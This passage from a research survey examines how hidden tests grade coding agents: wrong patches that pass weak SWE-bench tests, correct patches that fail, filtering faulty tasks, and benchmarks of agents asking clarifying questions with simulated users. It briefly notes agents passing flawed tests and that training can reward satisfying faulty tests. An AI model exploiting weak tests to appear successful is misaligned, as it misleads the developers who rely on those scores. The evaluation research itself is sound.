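Scale's page for the benchmark describes the original human checks but doesn't discuss either audit.

### Wrong programs that pass

Researchers usually look for false accepts by writing more tests and running them on programs that have already passed, as Liu and colleagues did with HumanEval.

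Estimates of how often SWE-bench's tests accept wrong patches vary. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two studies. In a manual analysis of 251 patches by an early agent, 12.75% were wrong but passed. In a study of three later systems on SWE-bench Verified, an average of 7.8% of passing patches were wrong.

A much higher figure comes from Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, who strengthened the tests for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified:

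1. A language model reads the issue, the accepted fix and its tests, and writes additional tests.
2. The model loosens any new test that depends on details of the accepted fix.
3. A program works out which lines of code the fix affects, and the model adds tests for lines that no test has run.
4. The model writes altered versions of the fix that are subtly wrong but still pass the original tests.
5. If an altered version also passes the new tests, the model adds a test that catches it.

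The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of 11,041 previously passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents. At least one patch failed in 251 of the 500 tasks. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

Most of the improvement came from tests written in the first two steps, which exposed wrong patches in 190 tasks. Covering the lines that no test had run raised the number of tasks to 198, and the altered fixes raised it to 251. The small gain from covering more lines fits Goodenough and Gerhart's finding that running every statement doesn't guarantee a good suite.

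In one task, Django's developers wanted to change how the framework passes a password to PostgreSQL, a database program. The accepted fix converts the password to text before passing it on. The original test uses only the password `'secret'`, which is already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. Those patches fail the new test, which uses a password that isn't text.

Whether those 25 patches were wrong depends on what the developers wanted. The issue asked for a different way of launching the program, and Yu and colleagues inferred from the accepted fix and the rules of the function it calls that conversion was needed. Someone who had set a numerical password would want it to work. But as with lists of lists in `dedupe`, the person writing the request may not have considered that case.

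The new tests were sometimes too strict. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 with tests that depended on details of the accepted fix, even though the model was supposed to remove such tests. They corrected these tests before calculating the 19.78%. Leaving out the 53 tasks altogether reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15.2%.

They also examined 100 rejected patches and found an error in every one. The logic was wrong in 47, and 35 fixed the main problem but missed unusual cases. This is good evidence that most rejections were deserved, although two of the paper's own authors judged the patches.

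An earlier system, UTBoost, rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, or about 1%. The difference came entirely from the tests. The true number of false accepts could be higher than either figure, because each count includes only the wrong programs that its tests exposed.

### What a pass or a failure tells a developer

The chance that a passing program is right depends on both kinds of error and on how often the agent is right to begin with. Let *r* be the share of programs that are right, *a* the share of right programs that the tests reject, and *b* the share of wrong programs that they accept. Then

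$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{r(1-a)}{r(1-a) + (1-r)b}$$

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{ra}{ra + (1-r)(1-b)}$$

Suppose an agent writes 100 programs, 60 of them right, and the tests reject 20% of the right programs and accept 10% of the wrong ones. These error rates are close to Datacurve's figures for SWE-Bench Pro. The tests would pass 48 right programs and 4 wrong ones, so 92% of the passing programs would be right. They would fail 12 right programs and 36 wrong ones, so 25% of the failing programs would also be right.

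The next table keeps the same error rates and changes the agent.

| Programs that are right | Programs that pass | Right programs among passes | Right programs among failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 31% | 77% | 9% |
| 60% | 52% | 92% | 25% |
| 90% | 73% | 99% | 67% |

When a weak agent writes the programs, nearly a quarter of those that pass are wrong. A strong agent's passing programs are almost always right, but the tests also reject correct programs, which make up two-thirds of its failures. This is why audits of the tasks that a strong model fails find so many flaws. An all-or-nothing reward treats every failure alike, so as the agent improves, a growing share of the attempts that training discourages are correct.

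Studies of false accepts usually report the share of passing programs that are wrong, rather than *b*, the share of wrong programs that pass. In the middle row, where *b* is 10%, 4 of the 52 passing programs (7.7%) are wrong, which is close to the 7.8% average for the three systems on SWE-bench Verified. About 30% of the wrong programs would have to pass for 19.78% of passing programs to be wrong, as Yu and colleagues found.

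Errors cluster in certain tasks, but the calculation treats them as evenly spread. On the pylint task, the tests reject nearly every right program that doesn't happen to use the name `get_annotation`, while on a well-tested task they reject none. Giving the agent more attempts therefore doesn't average out the errors.

### Stricter tests and looser tests

A developer can reduce false accepts by adding tests, but each new test may also reject some right programs. Lu, Wang and colleagues (*SWEPatchTest*, 2026) measured both effects for tests written by coding agents. They collected 27,749 patches that passed the official tests and 54,830 that failed them, covering 619 tasks from three benchmarks. An agent wrote tests for each issue, and the researchers ran them on every patch.

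| Agent's model | Wrong patches rejected | Right patches accepted | Tasks with no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 88.57% | 50.20% | 9.21% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.91% | 66.76% | 7.11% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.12% | 76.47% | 5.49% |

The last column gives the share of tasks in which the agent's tests failed on the old code, passed with the accepted fix and classified all the other patches correctly. GPT-5.6-sol had the highest score of the 12 agents in the main comparison, but its tests rejected half of the correct patches.

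"Right" here means only that a patch passed the official tests. Lu and colleagues removed tasks whose official tests seemed weak or too dependent on one solution, but some doubtful labels remain. In one issue, the web server Caddy failed to start when a user gave it more than one default address. The agent's test doesn't check the order of the addresses, as the official tests do, so it accepted a patch that failed the official tests. It also required an error when the list was empty, so it rejected a patch that passed the official tests.

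The issue specifies neither point. To tell which suite was right about the order, we would have to know whether the user cared about it, just as with "remove the duplicates from this list". Comparing two suites shows where they disagree, but not which of them matches the user's intent.

Lu and colleagues' selection of tasks gives Datacurve's claims a little independent support. They kept 110 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks but only 342 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731. They also removed tasks that most agents found easy, so the difference isn't entirely due to test quality.

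### Filtering out faulty tasks

Developers can discard tasks in which the request and the tests disagree. The Qwen Team does this for training data, using a language model as the judge. The model can open files and run commands in a task's environment, and its verdict is the majority of three votes.

The best version for checking whether tests match requests is also given the accepted fix. It had a precision of 76% and a recall of 87%. If a positive verdict means that the tests match, which is the natural reading, about a quarter of the tasks it approves have tests that don't match the request, and it rejects 13% of the tasks whose tests do match. Without the accepted fix, precision and recall were both about 79%.

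Even an imperfect filter can help. *The Verification Horizon* reports results for an internal model trained with and without the filter. Filtering improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, and results on SWE-bench Verified were similar. All three benchmarks use hidden tests, so part of the gain could come from the model getting better at satisfying faulty tests. That seems unlikely to explain much of the gain, since the filter removes tasks with similar faults from training.

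The team also found that tasks its model never solved were much more likely to be low quality, which is the pattern in the last column of the earlier table. A developer who picks tasks that a model often fails will collect bad tests along with hard problems.

Filtering removes vague requests as well as bad tests. This is a problem for anyone who wants to train assistants to understand people, because real users often make vague requests. A model trained only on the remaining tasks gets little training in how to handle such requests. Scale's approach, in which experts add the missing requirements to the prompt, keeps the task but also removes the vagueness.

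Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should publish its audit results, the hidden requirements behind its tests, checks for leaked solutions and a second score on any cleaner subset. This would at least let people see what a suite assumes. A list of hidden requirements would be useful for the pylint task, where it would include the name `get_annotation`. But someone would have to find the requirements before listing them, and finding them was the difficult part of both OpenAI audits.

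### Vetting tests with independent coders

A developer can also try out each proposed test on programs that several coding agents wrote from the same specification, without seeing the tests or each other's code. A separate agent proposes the tests without seeing the programs. The suite includes a test only if most of the programs pass it and at least one fails. The agents whose programs failed then revise them, knowing only which test they failed.

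This rule excludes tests that no program can pass and tests that every program passes. It would probably have excluded the pylint test too, because few agents would independently invent the name `get_annotation`. The rule doesn't require an accepted fix, so a developer could use it for new programs. It is still a proposal, without experimental results.

Yu and colleagues used a related check when they strengthened SWE-bench Verified. Their model wrote altered versions of each task's accepted fix, and three language models voted on which versions were still correct. If a new test rejected one of the correct versions, the model loosened the test. Even so, overly strict tests remained in 53 tasks, perhaps because versions of the same fix differ less than independently written programs would.

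But independent agents can share a misunderstanding, especially if they run on the same model. They can also agree on a reasonable interpretation that isn't the user's. Suppose five agents are asked to remove duplicates, and each has a 0.7 chance of keeping the original order and a 0.3 chance of sorting. The rule admits a test if three or four of the five programs pass it. A test that expects `[3, 1]` for `[3, 1, 3]` then has a 67% chance of being admitted, and a test that expects the sorted `[1, 3]` has a 16% chance.

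These chances are the same whichever user made the request. For the user who wants sorted output, the procedure is about four times as likely to admit the wrong test as the right one, even though every agent read the request sensibly and nobody made a coding mistake.

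## Do hidden tests teach agents to ask useful questions?

An agent rewarded for passing tests it cannot see should learn to ask when a request leaves out something the tests depend on. Training on ColBench had this effect for short functions, but its requests left out details that a simulated user could supply. Developers who train agents on repository issues often filter out vague tasks and have the agent work alone. If a detail is still missing, the agent can only guess, and it receives the full reward if the guess happens to be right.

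### Agents that ask only when told to

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, tested how agents handle vague issues. They took the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write a short summary of each that left out important details. Agents then worked in three settings:

- **Full:** The agent gets the original issue and the developers' discussion of it, and cannot ask questions.
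- **Hidden:** The agent gets only the summary and cannot ask questions.
- **Interaction:** The agent gets the summary and can question a simulated user. GPT-4o plays this user and has the original issue, the discussion and the names of the files to change.

Success in every setting was measured by SWE-bench's hidden tests. Interaction raised the success rate by up to 74% in relative terms over the Hidden setting, which would take a model from solving 20% of the issues to about 35%. The improvement was statistically significant for all six models.

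The models almost never asked questions without an explicit instruction, so to get these results, the researchers had to tell them in the prompt that the user had hidden details and that they should ask for them. Qwen 3 Coder still followed a fixed routine for SWE-bench tasks until the researchers added a phase in which it could write only questions.

A second experiment made questions optional. Each agent received either the full issue or the summary, with a prompt that encouraged questions mildly, moderately or strongly. The table combines results from both experiments. Its second column gives the success rate in the Interaction setting as a share of the rate in the Full setting.

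| Model | Share of Full success rate | Summaries it didn't ask about (mild prompt) | Summaries it didn't ask about (strong prompt) | Full issues it asked about (strong prompt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89% | 44% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | up to 80% | 81% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | up to 80% | 97% | 66% | 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 59% | 31% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54% | 57% | 6% | 93% |
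| Qwen 3 Coder | not stated | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model that rarely missed a summary and rarely asked a needless question. Llama asked about nearly everything when the prompt strongly encouraged questions, while Deepseek asked less as the encouragement grew. The summaries should have been easy to recognise, because the researchers had told GPT-4o to make them too abstract for an agent to solve. Real vague issues contain more code and error messages than these summaries did.

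### Do newer models ask more?

Those six models date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three later models a tool for asking the user questions and ran each on 100 underspecified office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

*HIL-BENCH* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder problem. Annotators created three to five gaps or contradictions in each of 300 tasks, half from SWE-Bench Pro and half database queries. Many gaps become apparent only after the agent has started work. A simulated colleague supplies a missing detail if the agent asks about it specifically, and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". The table shows the results for the SWE-Bench Pro tasks. A task counts as solved if any of three attempts passed.

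| Model | Solved with all details | Solved with the option to ask | Gaps it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |

The collapse results partly from the design. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking, and an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. If it asked about each of four gaps with probability 0.35, independently, it would ask about all four in only 1.5% of attempts. The last column is therefore the better measure, and by that measure these models missed about two-thirds of the gaps or more.

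Results on contest problems are similar. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClarifyCodeBench*, deleted one to three pieces of information from each of 419 LiveCodeBench problems and wrote a key question that would recover each piece. Among the six models they tested, strong coders were not reliably good at asking questions. Extra reasoning improved the code but hardly helped the models notice what was missing. *CONTRA* reports that GPT-5.5, when free to ask questions or write code immediately, asked only 15% of the key questions, though 59% of the questions it did ask matched a key question.

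So agents can become much better at passing hidden tests without becoming much better at asking questions. This counts against the idea that agents learn to ask simply by getting better at coding. It doesn't refute the prediction, which is about agents whose training includes vague requests and someone to question.

### ClarEval

An agent that asks questions may still waste its user's time. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) measured how many missing facts eleven coding models and agents recovered and how long they took. The benchmark starts from 750 complete problems, 150 from HumanEval and 600 from LiveCodeBench. GPT-4o wrote three vague versions of each, making 2,250 tasks. One version omits the goal, another omits technical conditions such as the sort order, and the third replaces a precise term with a loose one such as "clean up". Three senior engineers checked the drafts, and the team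 discarded or rewrote about 12% of them.

The simulated user follows a script. If the agent asks about order, for example, the script replies "Sort it descending." Li and colleagues give less credit for a fact that the agent recovers late:

$$\text{EAR} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in R} \frac{1}{\log_2(\text{turn}(p) + 1)}$$

Here *P* is the set of missing conditions, *R* is the subset the agent recovered, and turn(*p*) is the turn in which it recovered condition *p*. A condition counts as 1 if the agent recovers it in the first turn, 0.63 in the second and 0.5 in the third.

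| Model or agent | Missing conditions recovered | Average turn | EAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT5-Coder | 95.1% | 1.49 | 0.722 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 93.0% | 1.90 | 0.605 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 64.0% | 1.65 | 0.456 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 64.3% | 2.40 | 0.365 |
| Aider with GPT-5 | 39.6% | 1.58 | 0.290 |

The average turn on which an agent recovers a condition is misleading by itself because it leaves out the conditions the agent never recovered. Aider with GPT-5 looks nearly as quick as GPT5-Coder but recovered less than half as many conditions. GPT5-Coder tended to put several questions in one message, whereas Qwen2.5-Coder would ask about the data type, wait for the answer and only later ask about the sort order.

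In ClarEval, GPT-4o passed the hidden tests on 8.94% of the vague tasks and on 89.02% after receiving the missing information. Tasks with loose terms had the lowest success rate, at 6.71%. But every agent's instructions encouraged it to ask questions, so ClarEval doesn't show what these agents would do unprompted.

### SWE-Clar

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, moved to larger projects and more recent models. They based 100 tasks on jobs from Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, each of which had paid at least $4,000. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, read the messages between the original clients and freelancers and extracted the requirements, and two reviewers with industry experience checked the tasks. Grading goes as follows:

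1. The agent receives an incomplete request and some project files.
2. It questions a simulated client who knows all the requirements. Another model checks each reply before the agent sees it.
3. When the agent decides that it has asked enough, the system copies the conversation into two separate runs.
4. In the first run, the agent writes the software without further help. It succeeds only if the software passes every hidden acceptance test.
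5. In the second run, it answers three to seven questions about what the client wants. A model compares its answers with reference answers and gives each one 1, 0.5 or 0.

Using separate runs keeps the agent from seeing the questions in step 5 before it writes the software. Those questions could reveal requirements it had missed.

| Model | Tasks passed | Score for understanding |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 87.5% |
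| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 84.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 78.1% |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55% | 81.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 76.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 71.8% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 73.2% |

Two of the models also attempted every task without a client and again with the complete requirements.

| Model | No questions | With questions | Complete requirements |
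|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions closed 62% of the gap for Luna and 52% for Flash. Ambig-SWE uses a less strict measure, which also gives a model credit for tasks it could solve without asking. Luna would score 65% on that measure.

The agents could ask as many questions as they liked, but they ended the conversation when the client had fully explained an average of only 34% to 54% of the initially hidden requirements, depending on the model. The agents had instructions to check that important agreements were clear, so even recent models that know they should ask are poor judges of when they have asked enough.

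Letting the agents ask while they wrote the code lowered Luna's success rate from 49% to 26% and Flash's from 39% to 13%. Li and colleagues suspect that the agents confused old assumptions with new answers. These results don't imply that an agent should ask before looking at anything, since SWE-Clar's agents could inspect the project files first. Trinh and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it couldn't.

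### Rewarding the questions themselves

Some researchers have trained models to ask clarifying questions but did not use test results as the reward. *Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (2025) describes ClarifyCoder, a model trained on examples of clarification. It asked questions on 63.6% of unclear problems, and its rate of good questions was 51.9%, more than double that of the models it was compared with. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B with a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward for the share of gaps covered. The model asked better questions and also solved more tasks. Training on database tasks improved its questions on repository tasks, and vice versa.

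In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) used hidden test results once, to estimate which kinds of information matter, and built a reward from the estimates. They explain that rewarding their model for passing the tests would have taken more compute, because every set of questions would have required a full attempt at the task, with up to 30 steps. The result also wouldn't have shown which question had helped.

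Researchers read developers' comments on 112 SWE-bench issues that the developers had rated as badly underspecified, and sorted the missing information into six kinds. GPT-5 then rewrote the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, leaving out different kinds of information each time. On a sample of 700 rewritten issues, an agent's success rate was 23.7%, compared with 43.8% with the complete text.

To rank the six kinds, the researchers trained a model to predict success from which kinds an issue contained, and calculated Shapley values. A Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when one kind of information joins the others, over every order in which they could be added:

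$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

*N* is the set of all *n* kinds, and *v*(*S*) is the predicted success rate when an issue contains the kinds in *S*. In an invented example with two kinds, the prediction is 20% with neither, 35% with error information alone, 25% with expected behaviour alone and 38% with both. Error information adds 15 points if it comes first and 13 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 14. The value of expected behaviour is 4. The researchers ranked the kinds by the average size of these values, ignoring their signs, so the ranking shows how strongly each kind affects the prediction but not whether it raises or lowers it.

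| Kind of information | Issues missing it | Weight in the reward | Share of GPT-5's questions | Share of CLARITI's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error information | 65% or 33% | 0.340 | 10.2% | 26.4% |
| Implementation details | 37% | 0.184 | 16.4% | 12.3% |
| Version and environment | 3% | 0.163 | 19.5% | 16.1% |
| Steps to reproduce the problem | 12% | 0.143 | 30.2% | 19.6% |
| Expected behaviour | 33% or 65% | 0.105 | 21.5% | 16.7% |
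| External references | 15% | 0.065 | 2.2% | 5.5% |

The paper's table gives frequencies of 65% for error information and 33% for expected behaviour, but its text reverses them. The paper uses the figures in the text to argue that the information people most often omit isn't the information that matters most. If the table is right, error information is both the most often omitted and the most important, and the argument loses its main example. Five annotated issues in the appendix list expected behaviour as missing four times and error information three times, but that is too few to show which figures are correct.

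The researchers then trained CLARITI, a small model that only writes questions and passes the answers to a coding agent. Its reward is the average of four scores:

1. The share of questions that the issue doesn't already answer.
2. The share that are specific to the issue and don't repeat one another.
3. The share that the user could answer. A language model counts a question as answerable if the full issue contains the answer and the shortened one doesn't.
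4. The average weight of the kinds of information the questions ask for.

If a set of questions does too badly on one score, it earns no reward for that score or the later ones.

| Source of questions | Issues solved | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| None, with the full issue | 41.6% | 0 |

The evaluation used 250 issues, so CLARITI's lead over GPT-5 amounts to only three issues. Its main advantage is that it needed 41% fewer questions. Training without the third score reduced success to 24.4%, barely better than asking nothing, and training without the fourth reduced it to 32.0%. But only about 37% of the questions from either CLARITI or GPT-5 were answerable, so most would have wasted the user's time.

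### Questions about the tests and questions about the goal

CLARITI's weights come from hidden-test results, so a question counts as relevant if it asks for the kind of information that helps an agent pass those tests, whether or not the user cares about the answer. As in the assistance game, a question about something that no test checks has no value.

The low weight of expected behaviour makes this a practical concern, because asking what should happen is the most direct way to learn what someone wants. GPT-5 asked roughly one such question per issue, and CLARITI asked roughly one for every two issues.

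Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig suggest that error messages rank higher because they point the agent towards the faulty code. This is a good explanation for bug reports, where a description of the error often implies the expected behaviour. For example, if someone reports that `dedupe` crashes on lists of lists, the agent can infer that the function shouldn't crash on them.

The tests could also explain why expected behaviour ranked low. The median SWE-bench task has only one test for new behaviour, so much of what a user writes about expected behaviour may not affect the result. The ranking is also harder to interpret because GPT-5 could see the tests and the accepted fix when it rewrote the issues, and it could blur expected behaviour instead of removing it if the issue would otherwise sound unnatural. Blurring would make expected behaviour look less important than it is, but the same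 exception applied to error information, which still ranked first. The confidence intervals also overlap. The ranking is therefore too uncertain to show that expected behaviour matters little even for passing the tests, and it is not evidence of how much users care about it.

Other results show more clearly that a question can help an agent pass without revealing anything about the goal. In Ambig-SWE, Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% of issues when the simulated user had told it which files to change and 38% when the user hadn't. For Deepseek-v2, the rates were 13% and 5%, though for both models the issues in each group may have differed in difficulty. Vijayvargiya and colleagues note that an agent can find the files by itself, and few users would consider "Which files should I change?" a question about what they want.

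Some of the improvement in SWE-Clar may have a similar cause. The acceptance tests run the software through an agreed entry point, with fixed input and output formats, and the agent has to learn some of these details from the client. An agent that built the right software with a different entry point would fail, like one that chose another name for pylint's `get_annotation`. These questions are reasonable, because real clients care how their software connects to other systems. But the rise from 6% to 49% doesn't separate understanding the client's business from learning how the tests call the program. For vague requests, ClarEval avoids this problem by correcting function names before it tests the code.

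CONTRA chooses questions by testing whether their answers would change a program's output. For each possible question, it generates two answers, writes three programs for each answer and runs all six on at least seven inputs. It keeps the question only if the two groups of programs consistently produce different outputs on at least one input. With GPT-5-mini, this check raised the share of useful questions from 28% to 36%, but lowered the share of key questions that CONTRA asked from 39% to 35%. Fang and colleagues give "Should this operation modify the original object or return a new one?" as an example of a good clarifying question. CONTRA would discard this question for `dedupe` if it compared only the returned lists.

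A benchmark can avoid circular scoring by judging questions without running tests. ClarEval and ClarifyCodeBench do this by checking whether a question recovers information that somebody removed from the original text. The limitation is that the original text becomes the standard for what matters. If it never mentioned lists of lists, a question about them counts as useless, and CLARITI's judge would label it unanswerable. Yet a user who had never considered lists of lists might be able to answer immediately. An agent trained on such scores would learn not to ask about anything its user hadn't already written down.

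SWE-Clar's second run is the best check on whether passing tests reflects understanding. Depending on the model, an agent's code passed the tests for a requirement 86% to 91% of the time when the agent explained that requirement correctly, and 34% to 68% of the time when its explanation was wrong. Across the nine models, explanation and test scores correlated at 0.89. Tests can therefore be a good guide to whether an agent has understood a requirement they cover, although a pass doesn't prove it.

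SWE-Clar's questions and tests come from the same list of requirements, so neither can reveal anything else the client wanted. Li and colleagues also excluded design work that was hard to grade objectively. Their simulated client is given at the start what the real client explained over the course of the job. About 31% of the requirements missing from the original requests emerged after the first quarter of the conversation, and some clients may not have decided on them before then.

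This circularity would be harmless if the test suite were complete, but developers train on the suites they have, and agents don't learn to ask about requirements those suites don't test.

### What a question costs the user

In the earlier calculation, passing the tests is worth 1 and each question carries a penalty of *c*, so asking is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of passing by more than the total penalty. The CLARITI results give a rough upper limit for *c*. CLARITI's three questions raised the success rate by 14.4 percentage points, or 4.8 points each, so they are worthwhile if *c* is below 0.048. GPT-5's questions added only 2.6 points each, which lowers the limit to 0.026. If *c* were 0.03, a user would be better off with CLARITI's questions than with none, but worse off with GPT-5's than with none.

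None of these studies measured *c* with real users, and the benchmarks use simple penalties instead. Fang and colleagues lower a model's score when it asks for more or fewer rounds than the task needs. Trinh and colleagues score an agent by combining the share of gaps it covers with the share of its questions that are relevant, so an agent that needed 50 questions to cover four of five gaps would score 14.5%.

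These penalties treat all questions as equally demanding. A user can name a Python version in seconds, but one of GPT-5's questions in the CLARITI study asked for a minimal project and the file it generated. Counting turns can also give a different result from counting questions. GPT5-Coder tends to group its questions, which saves turns but gives the user more to read at once.

An agent doesn't need to ask the user questions it can answer itself. In Ambig-SWE, the two Claude Sonnet models explored the code before asking and averaged about four questions. Qwen 3 Coder asked immediately and averaged six, including some it could have answered by reading the code.

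### Stating an assumption and going on

An agent can also make a choice, tell the user what it chose and continue. If asked to "remove the duplicates from this list", it could keep the original order and add, "I kept the values in their original order. Tell me if you want them sorted." Every user has to read the note, but only those who want a different order have to reply.

The earlier calculation favoured delivering the code and waiting for an objection, but it assumed that users could check the output without effort. Suppose instead that the agent delivers the code with a note stating its assumption. Reading the note takes the user effort *r*, and answering a question or correcting a wrong assumption takes effort *c*. If the assumption is right with probability *p*, stating it takes less effort on average than asking first when *r* is less than *pc*. With *p* = 0.7, reading the note must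 take less than 70% of the effort of answering a question, which should usually be true of a short sentence about the order of a list.

The comparison changes if a mistake becomes harder to correct over time. CONTRA points out that this can happen when later code depends on the agent's assumption. An agent that is about to choose a database format for a large project should therefore ask, even if it would only leave a note about `dedupe`. It can make the question easier by proposing an answer. In SWE-Clar, the agent can describe its plan, and the simulated client confirms or corrects it.

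*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* distinguishes between gaps that cause failure, benign gaps that the agent can get past anyway, and "divergent" gaps that lead to valid output the user didn't intend. Notes are most useful for divergent gaps because the program runs without an error, so the user may not realise that the agent made a choice.

The usual ways of grading with hidden tests give an agent no reason to write such notes. SWE-bench's grader runs the patch and doesn't evaluate any accompanying message. ColBench ends when the assistant submits its function, and ClarifyCodeBench makes the model choose between asking a question and returning its final code. A sorted list with a clear explanation fails the same tests as a sorted list without one. The assistance game could reward the explanation, but only if the user can respond to the first version and the tests run only on the second.

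## Can a simulated user stand in for a programmer?

An assistant can learn to ask questions only if someone answers them, and training may take thousands of conversations. Developers therefore replace the programmer with a simulated user. Most of the evidence on clarifying questions comes from these simulated conversations.

The realism of the hidden-test model depends on the simulated user. In training, the assistant works with a user who knows from the start what the finished program must do. Even the simulated builder in AssistanceZero could see the whole house it was meant to build. If real programmers behave differently, good results with a simulated user may not carry over to them.

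### How a simulated user works

A typical session goes as follows:

1. The developer gives a language model the full goal, such as a list of requirements or a reference program, with instructions on how to behave.
2. The model writes a short opening request that leaves most of the goal out.
3. After each reply from the assistant, the model answers a question, adds a requirement, objects or accepts the work.
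4. The session ends when the simulated user has nothing left to ask for, gives up or reaches a limit on the number of turns.
5. A grader runs the hidden tests on the code.

If the assistant asks whether `[1, 2]` and `[2, 1]` count as duplicates, a programmer who had never considered this could look at the data and decide. A simulated user has only the goal it received, so if the goal doesn't contain the answer, the model can refuse to give one, as the simulated colleague in Trinh et al. does by replying "irrelevant question", or make one up.

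Simulated users also tend to be too agreeable. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, argue that chat models make poor users because they are trained to be helpful assistants. In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it wasn't sure and asked for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, stayed in its role only 39% of the time. In another, the assistant suggested doing something else, and GPT-4o kept to its original request 71% of the time. A simulated user this agreeable might drop a request for sorted output because the assistant proposed keeping the original order, but a real person who wanted sorted output wouldn't.

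The researchers then trained a small model, UserLM-8b, on 343,951 real ChatGPT conversations to write the user's side. It stayed in its role 94% of the time and kept to its request 95% of the time. They had GPT-4o and UserLM-8b each play the user in 65 short programming and maths tasks, with GPT-4o as the assistant. The assistant scored 74.6% with GPT-4o as the user and 57.4% with UserLM-8b.

Naous, Laban and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic, but the comparison included no real people, and some of the drop may have come from information that UserLM-8b left out or demands that it made up. It conveyed only about 76% of the information in the goal, compared with 85% for GPT-4o, and often added demands of its own, such as that the function be named `rabbit`. An assistant gets no credit for meeting an invented demand when the tests were written beforehand, and may fail them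 by doing so.

### Revealing requirements one at a time

*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) took 75 tasks from three benchmarks and gave the complete instructions to a simulated user instead of the assistant. This user is a terse senior developer who starts with a vague request, reads the assistant's files and raises requirements one by one. The researchers chose this type of user because it was the most common in a large collection of recorded sessions. The table compares the share of tasks each assistant solved when it had the complete instructions and when it worked with the simulated user.

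| Assistant | Complete instructions | Simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT 5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.7% |

The researchers had GPT 5.5 label the causes of failure. Technical bugs and forgotten requirements each accounted for about a third of the labels. In about 12%, the simulated user had never mentioned a requirement that the tests checked. Those failures may reflect the simulated user's behavior more than the assistant's, though an assistant can also cause them by stopping early. Kimi K2.6, for example, usually submitted its work after the first correction.

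The developer's fussy manner explains only a small part of the drop. Raghavendra and colleagues also tried a plain simulated user who explains the requirements when the assistant asks. GPT 5.5 solved 29.3% of the tasks with this user, compared with 25.3% with the fussy developer played by the same model. So about four-fifths of GPT 5.5's drop from 48.0% occurred even with the plain user, as did about three-quarters of Opus 4.8's drop.

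Which model plays the developer may also matter. Opus 4.8 solved 22.7% of the tasks when Opus 4.7 played the developer and 30.7% when GPT 5.5 did. The difference is only six tasks and could be chance, but GPT 5.5 also inspected the assistant's work four to five times as often.

### The four users in SWE-Journey

Deng and colleagues give each simulated user a hidden checklist of subtasks and a confidence score. The score starts at 50 out of 100 and can change by up to 10 points a turn. As it rises, the user trusts the assistant more and controls it less. At zero, the user abandons the session, as a dissatisfied customer might switch to another product. An assistant that loses the maximum each turn therefore has about five turns. A second model checks each of the user's messages before it reaches the assistant, and returns it for rewriting if the message gives away hidden information or reveals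 the goal at an unnatural pace.

The table shows how the four users differ, with averages for 13 assistants. The fourth column gives the share of tests for requested features that passed at the end of the session.

| Simulated user | Goal | Checks the work | Tests passed | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-coder | Changes direction | No | 23.0% | 13.6 |
| Product manager | Stable | No | 30.5% | 7.8 |
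| New developer | Changes direction | One check | 35.6% | 25.8 |
| Software architect | Gains detail | Systematically | 78.5% | 25.9 |

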